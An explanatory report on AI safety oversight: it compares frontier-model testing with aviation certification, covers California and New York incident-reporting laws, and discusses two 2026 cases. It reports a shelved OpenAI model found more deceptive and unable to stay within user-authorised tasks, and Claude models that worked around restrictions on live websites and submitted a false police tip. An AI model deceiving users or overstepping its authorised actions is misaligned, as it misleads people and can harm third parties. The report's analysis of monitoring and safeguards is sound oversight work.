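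In aviation, EASA asks whether a model does a defined task well enough within defined operating conditions. A general-purpose model has no such limits on its use, so a company looks for a few severe harms and judges whether its safeguards would prevent them. Nobody can yet express most of these harms as formal properties that a verifier could check, so companies rely on tests, red-teaming and monitoring.

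The company also sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has reached it, whereas in aviation and medicine the developer has to convince a regulator.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will have similar requirements from 1 January 2027. California gives developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

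California's and New York's reporting deadlines both start when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. If a model causes a serious incident on 1 July and the developer discovers it on 1 September, the developer can report it to California as late as 16 September. New York's shorter deadline would bring the report forward by 12 days, while better monitoring could bring it forward by up to two months.

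The laws also leave out most small failures. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but regulators may not hear of minor failures that could warn of worse ones. In aviation, by contrast, EASA wants developers to collect data on near misses as well as accidents.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

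The decision shows that testing before release can prevent the release of a commercially important model, even when no law sets the standard it must meet. It also shows that robustness certificates can miss deception. A model may deceive its users consistently, and a proof that small changes to a prompt do not alter its answer would not reveal the deception.

Outsiders cannot tell from one failed model how many faulty models pass OpenAI's tests. To estimate that, they would need to know how OpenAI chose the tests, how often earlier models failed them, and what problems appeared after release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

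### Anthropic finds unintended actions months later

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

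In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (The Business Times, 2026) covered the case.

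Some of these actions happened during evaluations, so the tests meant to reveal problems before release were causing them outside the company. An evaluation with access to the live internet is already a form of deployment and needs its own runtime monitor and fallback. A simple rule, such as blocking every form a model tries to submit to an outside website during a test, could have stopped the tip without any judgement about the model's intentions.

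Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents the same failure from recurring but makes the tests less like real use, where models can access websites. A simulated internet could restore some of that realism, though only for the sites and responses its designers thought to include.

The delay matters more than the harm in this case. The site treated the tip as spam, so the usual visible signs of an accident were missing. If the police had acted on the tip, an innocent person might have come under suspicion weeks before Anthropic knew what its model had done. The California deadline would probably not have applied, since a false tip that injures nobody is unlikely to meet the definition of a critical incident.
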